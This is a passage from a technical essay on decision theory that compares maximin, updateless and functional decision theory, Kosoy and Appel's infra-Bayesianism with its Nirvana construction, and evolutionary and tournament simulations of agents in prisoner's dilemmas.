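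Keeping the missing branch as an added term avoids that drawback, because the agent never drops a model. But her choice still depends on a prize she can't win. If yellow would have paid y, where y is between 0 and 1, black guarantees 2y/3 and red guarantees 1/3, so she bets on black only if y is above 1/2.

Siniscalchi argues that an agent who makes Ellsberg's choices cannot always have both dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan she thought best at the start, and consequentialism, which means ignoring whatever can no longer happen. (Brandl and Brandt use "consequentialism" for a different axiom.) If she keeps her plan when the two conflict, she gives up consequentialism, as UDT agents do when they refuse to pay a blackmailer because their policy prevented other threats. Al-Najjar and Weinstein could ask either agent why an outcome she has already ruled out should affect what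 she does now. The best answer is that the policy as a whole guarantees 2/3. A bet on black no longer does once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, so she has to care about the policy for its own sake or have committed to it.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people make Ellsberg's choices because caution works well against opponents who can rig the odds, and people keep the habit even with urns that nobody has rigged. Siniscalchi doubts that so many experimental subjects in different countries are making this mistake. Either way, an agent whose opponents can read its policy does have to worry that they will rig the odds against it.

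### Paying in counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging gives an agent a further reason to be updateless, because it involves a predictor. Swap the sides of the coin in the earlier version, so that the request for $100 comes on tails and the $10,000 on heads. A maximin agent refuses to pay even if she compares whole policies, since the worst result of paying is a loss of $100 and refusing never costs anything. If the chance of heads is h, a policy of paying is worth

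10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100

which is positive if h is above 1/101, or about 1%. An agent who goes by worst-case expected value uses the lowest h in her set of models. If it is 0.4, paying is worth at least $3,940 and she pays. If it is 0.005, paying could lose her about $50 on average, so she refuses.

Once the coin lands tails, every updated model assigns probability 1 to tails, and refusing looks better under all of them. If the agent still counts the heads branch, she gets her original answer back, as she did in the urn case by counting the yellow branch. But the heads branch matters even to an agent with one model, because the payment on heads depends on what she would do on tails. The yellow prize was the same whichever bet she chose, so it mattered only because she had several models.

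Whether paying meets the security floor also depends on when she applies the floor. Refusing guarantees her $0. Before the toss, a policy of paying meets that floor if she thinks h is at least 1/101, but after tails she expects to lose $100 by paying. An agent can pay and still respect the floor only if the floor applies to policies.

An updateless agent can sometimes use evidence. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider a coin of unknown bias that the agent sees tossed several times before the toss that counts. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, she should use them to estimate the bias and, with these stakes, pay if she thinks the chance of heads is above 1/101. If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, she should pay regardless of what the practice tosses show.

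*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a predictor that returns every week with the same offer, based on the same coin toss. A UDT agent who pays once has the same reason to pay again, so she keeps paying forever for the sake of a world where the coin fell the other way. The post argues that this makes sense only if she trusts her initial beliefs. Suppose those beliefs gave a 50% chance to a world ruled by lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. She would then refuse to pay on Earth, which has no such lizards. The post suggests that agents should eventually update on each fact they learn, but does not fully endorse this as a rule.

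An agent who maximizes worst-case expected value reacts differently to the lizards. Suppose her models put the chance of the lizard world anywhere from 0 to 1/2, and on Earth the coin is fair. If the lizards give $1 million to anyone who would refuse, refusing has a worst-case value of $0, because there may be no lizards. Paying is worth at least $2,475, so she pays. If the lizards instead impose a $1 million fine on anyone who would pay, paying could lose her nearly $500,000 on average, so she refuses. An agent with a single model that gave the lizards a 50% chance would refuse in both cases, since moving from the reward to the fine takes $1 million from both policies in the lizard world. The worst-case agent's switch is another failure of column linearity, the axiom that maximin breaks. Since imaginary fines sway her more easily than imaginary rewards, she has to be careful about which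 models she includes.

### Would the agent keep its own theory?

Before the draw from Ellsberg's urn, an agent who updates each model separately would want to bind herself to bet on black. She therefore fails the test of reflective consistency, as CDT agents do in dilemmas with predictors. FDT's supporters present it as a theory that passes, but *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a case in which one version fails. Someone copies a deterministic agent, then randomly makes one of the two a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its own role before they play this game, where the inmate's payoff comes first:

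| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

In Yudkowsky and Soares's equations, an FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output for the observations it has made. The guard and the inmate have made different observations, and a procedure could tell guards to do one thing and inmates another. Each agent therefore treats the other's choice as independent of its own and defects, so they get −1 and 0. If both had a policy of cooperating in either role, they would get 3 and 4. An agent that knew it was about to play would rather have that policy than follow FDT.

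A commenter replied that Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy. That version cooperates, and the post's author accepted the correction. Dai had fixed the same fault in UDT by having it choose a whole policy.

Maximin gives different answers here for the same reason. If an agent knows its role and considers either choice by the other agent possible, defecting has the better worst outcome. If it chooses a policy before learning its role, and knows that its copy will follow the same policy, its possible payoffs are:

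| Policy | As inmate | As guard | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Always defect | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cooperate only as guard | 5 | −4 | −4 |
| Cooperate only as inmate | −5 | 6 | −5 |

The maximin policy is to cooperate in both roles.

A single game cannot show that an agent would always keep its theory. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs of more general results for UDT. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. Their simplest theorem concerns the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once, and it assumes that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. For any policy that involves rewriting oneself, another policy produces the same behaviour without rewriting. The two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

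This proof uses very little of expected utility theory. If two policies have the same expected utility under every model in a set, they also have the same lowest expected utility. An agent that chooses policies by worst-case expected value therefore has no reason to rewrite itself either, although Demski and colleagues consider only agents that maximise expected utility.

Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because one calculation settles every later choice, so the agent never has to trust a decision that it can't yet predict. They therefore turn to Dai's original version of UDT, which can get stuck with a poor policy because it chooses each response separately. They first assume that this never happens, but they think the result then depends too heavily on that assumption. Their last theorem relies more on the agent's knowledge of its own reasoning. The agent must know that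 it will use the same decision rule later, and it must value its future choices at least as highly as if it already knew what they were. Demski and colleagues compare the second requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The theorem also allows each act of self-modification to change only one response.

This more realistic theorem may not extend to worst-case expected value. The proof compares expected values through a chain of steps, and an agent with several models might have a different worst case at each step.

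The assumption about outward behaviour can also fail when programs read each other. Demski and colleagues give the example of an unfair environment that punishes agents for being written in C++ instead of Python. CliqueBot is similarly unfair, so a program that meets it has a reason to rewrite itself as an exact copy of it. FairBot gives a program less reason to do this because FairBot can cooperate with programs written differently.

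## Building an updateless agent that chooses by worst case

In the urn example, the agent kept to her plan by continuing to take into account the branch that had not occurred. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel built this method into infra-Bayesianism, a general theory of learning and choice that they began publishing in 2020. It is the most developed attempt to combine worst-case choice with the updateless choice of policies.

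They started from a problem about learning. A Bayesian agent can learn reliably if one of her hypotheses describes the world exactly. But the world contains the agent and perhaps others as complex as she is, so she cannot expect any hypothesis she can compute with to be exact. Kosoy said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that such a Bayesian is in effect wrongly certain that the world is simple.

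An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. If the world is an endless sequence of bits, one hypothesis might be that every second bit is zero. This hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which those bits are zero, however complicated the other bits are.

Economists had already used sets of probability distributions in this way, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that she and Appel contributed to the update rule, connected the sets to reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), and applied the result to problems like Newcomb's. She says it behaves more or less as FDT does on those problems.

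### Measures with an added constant

The theory's basic object is an affine measure, or a-measure, written (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over complete histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant, and in the simplest version neither λ nor b is negative. If f gives the payoff of each history, the a-measure values it at

a(f) = λ E_μ[f] + b

An ordinary probability distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0. After an observation, λ also reflects the probability the model assigned to that observation, and b holds the expected payoff from the branches the observation ruled out. In the urn example, λ was the probability that the ball was not yellow, and b was the expected value of the yellow prize.

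An infradistribution Ψ is a set of a-measures that meets some technical conditions. One is convexity, which means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The agent values f at the lowest figure that any member gives, and she chooses the policy π for which

inf over a in Ψ(π) of a(f)

is highest. Ψ(π) is the set that applies if she follows π, and letting it vary with π makes room for predictors. If every member is an ordinary probability distribution, Kosoy calls the set crisp, and the rule is maxmin expected utility applied to policies. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction that Kosoy and Appel now recommend over their own first posts, keeps to sets of this kind for simplicity.

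An agent who follows this rule meets the security floor before she observes anything, as long as she can randomise and nobody can foresee her draws. She does so for the same reason as an agent who maximises expected payoff.

When she learns that an event L has happened, she changes each a-measure by

(λμ, b) → (λμ restricted to L, b + λ × the expected payoff outside L)

She then rescales the whole set so that a payoff of 0 in every history is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 in every history is worth 1. The rescaling is the same for all her options, so it does not change which is best.

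As Kosoy acknowledges in the AXRP interview, the new constant depends on what she wants and on what she would have done if L had not happened. Two agents with the same hypotheses and evidence can therefore end up with different infradistributions because their goals differ. It is harder to say when an infradistribution is accurate if it reflects the agent's goals as well as her beliefs.

The constants also make the formalism flexible enough to express minimax regret. The set can consist of one a-measure for each possible state s, pairing the distribution that makes s certain with the constant c − m(s). Here m(s) is the best payoff available in s, and c is large enough to keep every constant above zero. An option's value is then c minus its largest possible regret, so choosing the highest value minimises the largest regret. Adopting infra-Bayesianism therefore does not settle Milnor's question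 of which rule to use under ignorance, because someone still has to decide which a-measures go into the set.

### When to average and when to take the worst

An infra-Bayesian agent isn't pessimistic about everything. She can have several hypotheses, each of them a set of distributions, and a prior that gives each hypothesis a weight. She takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages across them:

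value = Σ over i of wᵢ × [ min over P in Cᵢ of E_P(f) ]

where wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis i and Cᵢ is its set of distributions.

Suppose a hunter in the earlier stag hunt has two hypotheses. Under the first, her partner hunts stag with a probability of at least 0.9. Under the second, he might do anything. Hunting stag is worth at least 3.6 under the first and may be worth nothing under the second, while hunting hare always brings 3. If she gives the first hypothesis a weight of 0.9, hunting stag is worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, so she hunts stag. If she has no basis for weighing the hypotheses, she puts all their distributions in one set. Hunting stag is then worth 0 in the worst case, and she hunts hare.

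Critics have worried that such an agent would treat anything she did not understand as an enemy, and might destroy a physics laboratory because she could not predict one particle. The main defence against this is averaging over hypotheses. The agent can ignore a hypothesis under which she is doomed whatever she does, because it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. If only a drastic act would save her under some hypothesis, that hypothesis affects her choice only in proportion to its weight.

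What she can learn also depends on how she draws the sets. Suppose she is betting on a coin whose bias she doesn't know. If she thinks someone fixed the bias before the first toss, she can estimate it from the results and bet accordingly. But if she thinks someone may change the bias before every toss, she can't learn anything about the next toss from the earlier results.

### The Nirvana construction

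In reinforcement learning, a hypothesis normally describes what the agent will observe after each act. It has no obvious place for the claim that someone has predicted her policy. Kosoy and Appel found a way to express this claim using ordinary hypotheses and worst-case choice, and they call it the Nirvana trick. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is never wrong, it works like this:

1. Describe a separate environment for each prediction. In one, the predictor expected one-boxing and filled the closed box. In the other, it expected two-boxing and left the box empty.
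2. Assign no probabilities to the two environments.
3. If the agent's act contradicts the prediction, send her to Nirvana, an imaginary state with an infinite payoff.
4. Judge each policy by its worst environment.

| | One-boxing predicted, box full | Two-boxing predicted, box empty | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Two-box | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

The agent one-boxes. Without the third step, the payoffs that are now infinite would be 0 for one-boxing and 11 for two-boxing, and she would two-box. Nirvana gives her no reason to prefer a policy, because she judges each policy only by its worst environment. It removes the mispredictions from the comparison, much as an FDT agent facing a copy of herself excludes lone defection from the possible outcomes.

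Kosoy defends the imaginary paradise in the AXRP interview on the grounds that the agent will never see evidence against it, because an accurate predictor never makes the mistake that would lead there. She also offers a more natural reading, in which a misprediction leads to an empty set of probability distributions, which is how the theory represents something a hypothesis forbids. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the table stays the same. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, one of the original technical posts, works out the version with an infinite payoff. According to the post, the mathematics would be cleaner if Nirvana gave the highest ordinary reward forever, but that version covers fewer problems.

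The construction is a weak argument for caution, because an agent who judged each policy by its best environment would also one-box if a misprediction sent her somewhere infinitely bad. One-boxing would then be worth 10 and two-boxing 1. Kosoy accepts this, but defends worst-case choice because an agent who uses it and can learn that a hypothesis is true will eventually get at least the payoff that the hypothesis guarantees. Choosing by best case offers no similar guarantee.

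Nirvana even makes the agent careless about the possibility that the predictor is wrong. In MacAskill's case, suppose she treats the predictor as infallible and considers a plan to take the left-hand box even if she sees a bomb in it. Under that plan, seeing the bomb would mean the prediction was wrong, so she ignores that outcome and adopts the plan. A maximin agent who counted the predictor's rare errors would take the right-hand box. To be cautious about errors, an infra-Bayesian agent has to include them in her hypothesis, for instance by letting the predictor's accuracy lie anywhere between two limits. If the problem repeats, she can discover her mistake, because a misprediction that doesn't lead to Nirvana refutes the hypothesis that the predictor is infallible.

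Randomising causes a technical problem too. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between one-boxing and two-boxing, she has an even chance of contradicting the prediction, whichever it was. Her expected payoff is then infinite in both environments, so under the rule she should toss the coin. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by allowing only deterministic policies. The agent can still use a coin, but it counts as part of the environment, where it might be biased or a predictor might foresee how it will land.

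### Which predictor problems it can handle

Counterfactual mugging works the same way as Newcomb's problem. Whether an agent plans to pay or refuse, a fair coin gives her an even chance of contradicting a predictor that expected the opposite, so only the environment with the correct prediction matters. She therefore compares the two policies as a UDT agent would, and pays even after losing the coin toss.

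She answers Newcomb's problem as an EDT agent does, but an EDT agent would refuse to pay here. They also differ on XOR blackmail, in which a predictor sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: her house has termites, or she would pay on receiving the letter. An EDT agent pays because, once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that her house has no termites. But a policy of paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, and it costs her $1,000 whenever there are none. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the policies, so she refuses.

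Kosoy claims in the interview that if a problem of this kind repeats and the agent's prior includes the right hypothesis, the agent's payoff converges to that of the UDT policy. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, a more recent paper, treats these problems, including several versions of Newcomb's, as situations the agent faces repeatedly.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is harder. Suppose the predictor fills the first box only if it expects the agent to one-box after seeing that the box is full.

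| Policy | One-boxing predicted, box full | Two-boxing predicted, box empty | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One-box only if full | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| One-box only if empty | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Always two-box | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

An agent who would one-box on seeing a full box may find an empty one because the predictor wrongly expected her to two-box. She never sees a full box, so she cannot contradict the prediction and does not reach Nirvana. One-boxing only if the box is full therefore has the same worst case as always two-boxing. The agent has no reason to prefer it, even though with a correct predictor it would earn 10 and always two-boxing would earn 1.

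Kosoy and Appel call the missing condition pseudocausality, which means that the environment may respond to what the agent would do in some situation only if that situation has a chance of arising. Kosoy tentatively suggests this as a reasonable standard of fairness for decision problems. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably disagree, since their agent one-boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

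Adding a little noise solves the problem. Suppose the box has a 1% chance of being filled regardless of the prediction. Then an agent who would one-box on seeing it full has some chance of contradicting a wrong prediction. This makes the second environment infinitely good for her, so one-boxing when the box is full is worth 10, while always two-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1.

When the problem contains no noise, the agent can add some by occasionally doing the opposite of what she intends. She then hypothesizes that the predictor forecasts her intention, a biased coin sometimes reverses it, and the contents of the box depend on the result. Another repair is to assign infinitesimal probabilities to situations that never arise, but this makes the mathematics much more complicated. Kosoy told AXRP that both repairs are "a little hacky", though she sees some justification for the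 first because learning agents often need to try things at random anyway.

### An analogy with proof search

Kosoy has also pointed out a formal analogy with modal updateless decision theory, a version of UDT that uses the same provability logic as FairBot. Roughly, a modal UDT agent looks for proofs that an act would lead to a given payoff, and takes the act with the best payoff it can prove.

Kosoy considers a single choice with payoffs between 0 and 1. She adds a perfect predictor, about whose prediction the agent has no information, and gives mispredictions a payoff of 1, which is the highest available. Let β be the agent's belief about this enlarged problem, Ωₐ the claim that the predictor expects act a, and Rᵤ the claim that her expected payoff is at least u if the predictor is right. The infra-Bayesian rule is then to choose the act with the highest u for which

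β and Ωₐ together imply Rᵤ

When the beliefs are crisp, this means that the agent keeps only the distributions in β under which the predictor expects a, and checks that each gives an expected payoff of at least u. Kosoy checked the analogy only for crisp sets, though she thinks it probably holds more generally.

"Provable" in the modal theory thus corresponds to "true in every model the agent allows". This helps explain why agents that rely on proofs tend to be cautious. One example is the agent in the discussion of Demski's post, which took the act with the highest proven minimum. The analogy does not show that two infra-Bayesian agents would cooperate as two FairBots do, because the FairBot result depends on Löb's theorem, which Kosoy's argument does not use.

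### A first working program

For several years, almost all work on infra-Bayesianism was theoretical. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first implementation of infra-Bayesianism as a learning program. The program handles only stateless problems, in which the agent's actions do not change the situation it faces next.

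An infradistribution usually has infinitely many members, but the lowest value always occurs at one of its corners, so the program stores only the corners. Updating never creates new ones. The program can combine hypotheses by taking their weighted average or by merging their sets without weights, and it can nest one kind inside the other. At each step it computes the worst-case value of every policy on a list, including randomised ones, draws an act from the best policy and updates its a-measures.

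Aryal and colleagues first gave the program a single a-measure and tested it on four bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or "arms", with unknown chances of paying out. Its choices exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian program, as the theory predicts.

They then tested the program on Newcomb's problem with the same prizes as before, and it chose the best policy on either side of the 0.55 accuracy threshold. But the program was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to consider. It also didn't need Nirvana, because its model already made the contents of the box depend on its policy. An EDT agent would have reached the same answer by the same arithmetic. The test shows that the program evaluates policies correctly, but it is weak evidence for choosing by worst case.

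Another test did involve unknown probabilities, which could change at every step. The first arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian program always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst it loses 0.3 per step compared with the first arm, while an agent that always chose the first could lose 0.5. Even if the first arm kept paying more, the program would not switch, because an adversary might lower that arm's probability once it did. Each Bayesian program in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who treated all the allowed combinations as equally likely would also choose the second arm.

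### The bandit with a hidden trap

The most informative experiment had two arms that paid 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the programs were not told which was which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian program assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but not to whether the world was safe. The Bayesian programs assigned probabilities to both. Some were greedy, meaning they always took the act with the highest expected payoff. Others used Thompson sampling, in which a program draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true.

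| Share of risky worlds | Program | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, correct prior | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |
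| 1% | Thompson sampling, correct prior | 1.5% | 1.6 |

Regret is how much less a program can expect to earn than someone who knew which world the program was in. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian program did far better than a greedy Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution increased its regret. It learned which arm was better so that it could avoid that arm, and so it gathered little evidence about whether the trap existed.

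The figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a trap that goes off once in 100 pulls. In a risky world, pulling the better arm then earns an average of 9.6 less per pull than avoiding it, while in a safe world it earns 0.4 more. Ignoring what the program might learn along the way, avoiding the better arm is the better choice if the chance of a risky world is above 4%. The badly wrong prior was 1%. A Bayesian who was just as unsure of the facts but had a prior of 10% would have had good reason to avoid the better arm. The experiment therefore shows that the infra-Bayesian program avoided disaster without such a prior, but not that avoiding disaster requires giving up probabilities.

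Aryal and colleagues had to judge which uncertainties to put weights on, because the theory does not settle this. They had the program average over which arm was better and take the worst case over whether the world was safe. Putting weights on the safe and risky worlds too would have made it an ordinary Bayesian, but without any weights it could not have learned which arm to avoid. The theory also guarantees nothing when the true world lies outside all the agent's sets.

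The experiments were also small, with few hypotheses and a finite number of outcomes. The program's total regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps. Aryal and colleagues say that work on problems with several steps is under way.

### Several infra-Bayesian agents together

Each of these tests had one learning agent. Kosoy developed the theory partly to deal with other agents, since two agents of equal complexity cannot both model each other exactly. But there are still no general results about how infra-Bayesian agents play each other.

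In the 2021 interview with AXRP, Kosoy said that an infra-Bayesian agent does as well as possible in zero-sum games, which is trivial because it already expects the worst. For other games, she thought it should be possible to prove that such agents come to play only rationalisable strategies, meaning those that are a best reply to some belief about opponents who reason in the same way. Each agent would then get at least its maximin payoff in the game restricted to those strategies. This would be a stronger guarantee than the security level, but she had not yet worked it out.

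Guaranteeing the ordinary security level would not be much of an achievement. *Fixed Points in Mortal Population Games* points out that an agent in a repeated two-player game can secure it by learning its own payoffs, without learning anything about the other player.

*Infra-Bayesian Haggling* describes an agent that plays a game repeatedly and has hypotheses about how the other players respond. The agent starts with an ambitious hypothesis, follows the best policy under it until something contradicts it, and then moves to a less ambitious one. It is therefore optimistic in choosing between hypotheses and pessimistic within each. One hypothesis is that the other players might do anything. Nothing can contradict this, so the agent always has a hypothesis left.

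The post proves that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least the payoff that hypothesis guarantees, provided it can always recover from its experiments. A player who punishes a single defection forever would break this condition. Because the agent does not randomise, the hypothesis that anything might happen guarantees only the best worst-case payoff available from an unmixed option. In the earlier zero-sum game this is −1, below the security level of −1/3.

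The post offers only conjectures about what happens when several such agents meet. In the prisoner's dilemma, both begin by defecting in the hope that the other will cooperate, and they lower their demands when this fails. If they do so at similar rates, the post expects them to end up cooperating most of the time. If one lowers its demands much faster, it may settle for the mutual defection payoff. The post conjectures that in any two-player game, either the outcome is close to efficient or one player gets only what it could have secured alone.

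With three players, haggling can stop too early. In one of the post's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if their respective requests are 3, 3 and 1, or 1, 1 and 3. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. With any other combination, they all get nothing. All three start by asking for 3, and if they lower their demands together, Alice and Bob reach 2 and stop there, even though everyone would have been better off with 3, 3 and 1.

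Kosoy, who originated the idea and guided the work, says in a review of *Infra-Bayesian Haggling* that the argument is informal and that there is "not even a rigorous conjecture at present". She still considers it a potentially important step.

Bayesian theory has meanwhile made progress on the problem that infra-Bayesianism was meant to avoid. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for Bayesian agents who are uncertain about that class. These agents can therefore include one another among their hypotheses. If they use Thompson sampling, they converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable multi-agent environment, even one they do not know at first. The paper treats computability mainly as a conceptual tool and does not offer a practical algorithm. In an approximate equilibrium, each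 player's expected payoff is at least close to her security level. But defecting in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the result does not ensure cooperation.

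## Comparing the theories in simulated populations

Little has been proved about how agents with different decision theories would fare in mixed company, but anyone can simulate it. The experimenter chooses a game, fills a population with agents of several types and pairs them at random many times. Types that earn more then leave more copies in the next generation. In the simplest version, which game theorists call replicator dynamics, a type that makes up a share x of the population and earns u on average will next make up a share of

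x × u / ū

where ū is the average payoff across the whole population and no payoff is negative.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few agents using another strategy can't spread once nearly everyone uses it. This requires that the newcomers earn less against the established strategy than it earns against itself, or that they earn the same against it but less against each other than the established strategy earns against them.

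A simulation like this measures a type's average payoff in one population, whereas maximin concerns the lowest payoff it could get in any population. A type with a low guaranteed payoff can still win if the opponents who would hurt it are rare.

### How the mix of opponents changes the result

Suppose a population playing the earlier prisoner's dilemma is one-third maximin players, who always defect, one-third PrudentBots, and one-third players who always cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a player who always defects.

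| | Against maximin players | Against PrudentBots | Against cooperators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin player | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7/3 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Constant cooperator | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the next generation, PrudentBots make up about 47% of the population, maximin players 37% and cooperators 16%. PrudentBots and maximin players earn the same against everyone except PrudentBots, so a PrudentBot's average lead over a maximin player is always 2p, where p is the PrudentBots' share of the population. If that share is 1%, the lead is only 0.02.

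FairBots would do less well in the PrudentBots' place, because they cooperate with constant cooperators. In equal thirds, FairBots and maximin players both average 7/3 and the cooperators average 2. FairBots beat maximin players only when they outnumber the cooperators. In a population of only FairBots and cooperators, everyone gets 3, so the FairBots don't keep the cooperators' numbers down. If the cooperators drift above half, a newly arrived defector earns more than anyone else. Maximin ranks constant defectors, FairBots and PrudentBots equally, but they can fare very differently in a population.

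The best-known tournaments show the same sensitivity. In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments for programs that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and tit for tat became famous as the winner. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes how researchers got the surviving Fortran entries from the second tournament running again and held a much larger one with every strategy available to them, from a library of more than 250. According to *A new preprint* (2025), tit for tat did not win, and the best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th. Almost all of the top 15 were trained by reinforcement learning. Even a tournament of that size includes only a small part of the strategies someone could write.

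### Tournaments on LessWrong

PrudentBot's results in the table are based on the assumption that it finds every proof it needs. Programs written by hobbyists have been less successful. The post *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament* invited LessWrong readers to submit programs that could see each other's code. Its sample entry cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with one particular program that always cooperates. The entry cooperates with copies of itself, but it isn't safe, because an opponent that cooperated with that particular program and defected against everyone else would get 5 and leave the entry with 0.

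The top three of the 21 entries scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored their opponents' code and acted at random, the winner with a bias towards defecting. Random programs are difficult for opponents that rely on simulation. But with so few entries and such small gaps, luck could easily have changed the order, so the result is better evidence that reading opponents' code is hard than that doing so is useless.

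In another LessWrong contest, described in *Prisoner's Dilemma as a Game Theory Laboratory*, entries played repeated games and could remember earlier turns of the current match, but they could not read their opponent's code or tell whether they were facing a copy of themselves. After a round robin, they competed for 100 generations in an evolving population. Under these rules, an FDT agent could treat its opponent's choice as tied to its own only if it had other grounds to think they reasoned alike, such as knowing that most of the population reasoned as it did.

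### FDT agents who can recognise each other

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) gives the agents an imperfect way to recognise each other. The paper discusses EDT but leaves it out of the simulations because of its "problems and unpopularity". The prisoner's dilemma experiment therefore has FDT agents, constant cooperators, and constant defectors representing CDT. Since defecting is also the maximin choice, the experiment compares FDT with maximin as well.

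Mutual cooperation pays 7 each and mutual defection 4 each. A lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator 1. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time and otherwise names one of the other two types at random. The FDT agents assume that any two of them who receive the same signal will make the same choice. With equal numbers of each type, they work out that they should cooperate when the signal says "FDT" and defect otherwise. In the first generation, the expected payoffs are:

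| | Against defectors | Against cooperators | Against FDT agents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Defector | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Constant cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

An FDT agent does slightly worse than a defector against the other two types because it sometimes mistakes them for FDT agents, but it more than makes up for this when it meets another FDT agent. Its average payoff against defectors is 3.85, just below the security level of 4. However, it doesn't expect to fall below that level when it cooperates, since its expected payoff from cooperating after an "FDT" signal is about 6.2.

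Topper ran this with 10,000 agents, pairing them 100 times per generation. In each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with odds that depended on their earnings, and 0.1% changed to a random type. FDT agents came to dominate the population. They also did well in six further runs with random payoffs.

How much of this depends on the signal? Let p be its accuracy, and let π be the probability that an opponent who looks like an FDT agent really is one. Against any other type, cooperating costs the agent 3. Against another FDT agent, a policy of cooperating on this signal is worth 7p + (1 − p), because the opponent cooperates only if it has recognised her too, while a policy of defecting is worth 4. She should therefore cooperate if

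π(6p − 3) > 3(1 − π), which simplifies to pπ > 1/2

In other words, her opponent must be more likely than not to be an FDT agent who has recognised her. With equal thirds, π equals p, so the signal must be right at least 71% of the time. Once the constant cooperators have died out and half of the remaining agents follow FDT, an accuracy of 0.65 is just enough and 0.6 is not. This fits the simulations, where FDT agents began to win at around 0.65 and had no advantage at 0.6 or below, since below the threshold they defect like everyone else.

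FDT agents also overcame defectors who outnumbered them about nine to one, but only with the help of mutation. When Topper switched mutation off, the ratio did not change. Mutation gives an agent a new type at random, so in a population that is mostly defectors it steadily replaces defectors with other types, however well those types perform. According to the paper, FDT agents began to cooperate when the two groups were about equal. That is odd if the signal was still right 90% of the time, since by the calculation above they should have started when they made up about 7% of the population.

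A more serious limitation is that nobody in the simulation can fake the signal. In a population made up only of FDT agents, each earns 6.7, a little less than 7 because they defect whenever they misread the signal. (Topper concedes that this is peculiar, since they all ought to know that the others follow FDT.) If a few defectors who looked exactly like FDT agents joined, each would earn 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 from the FDT agents, so defectors would spread until the signal was no longer worth trusting. Programs that read each other's code are much better protected against such impostors.

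The experiment is also a weak test of FDT, because an agent with no decision theory, only an instinct to cooperate with agents that look like itself, would have behaved the same way and earned the same. An EDT agent probably would have too, since another agent of its type with the same signal would be likely to match its choice. The simulation does show that a type that cooperates selectively with its own kind can displace one that always makes the maximin choice, if recognition is reliable enough and the signal is hard to fake.

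### Newcomb's problem and a guessing game

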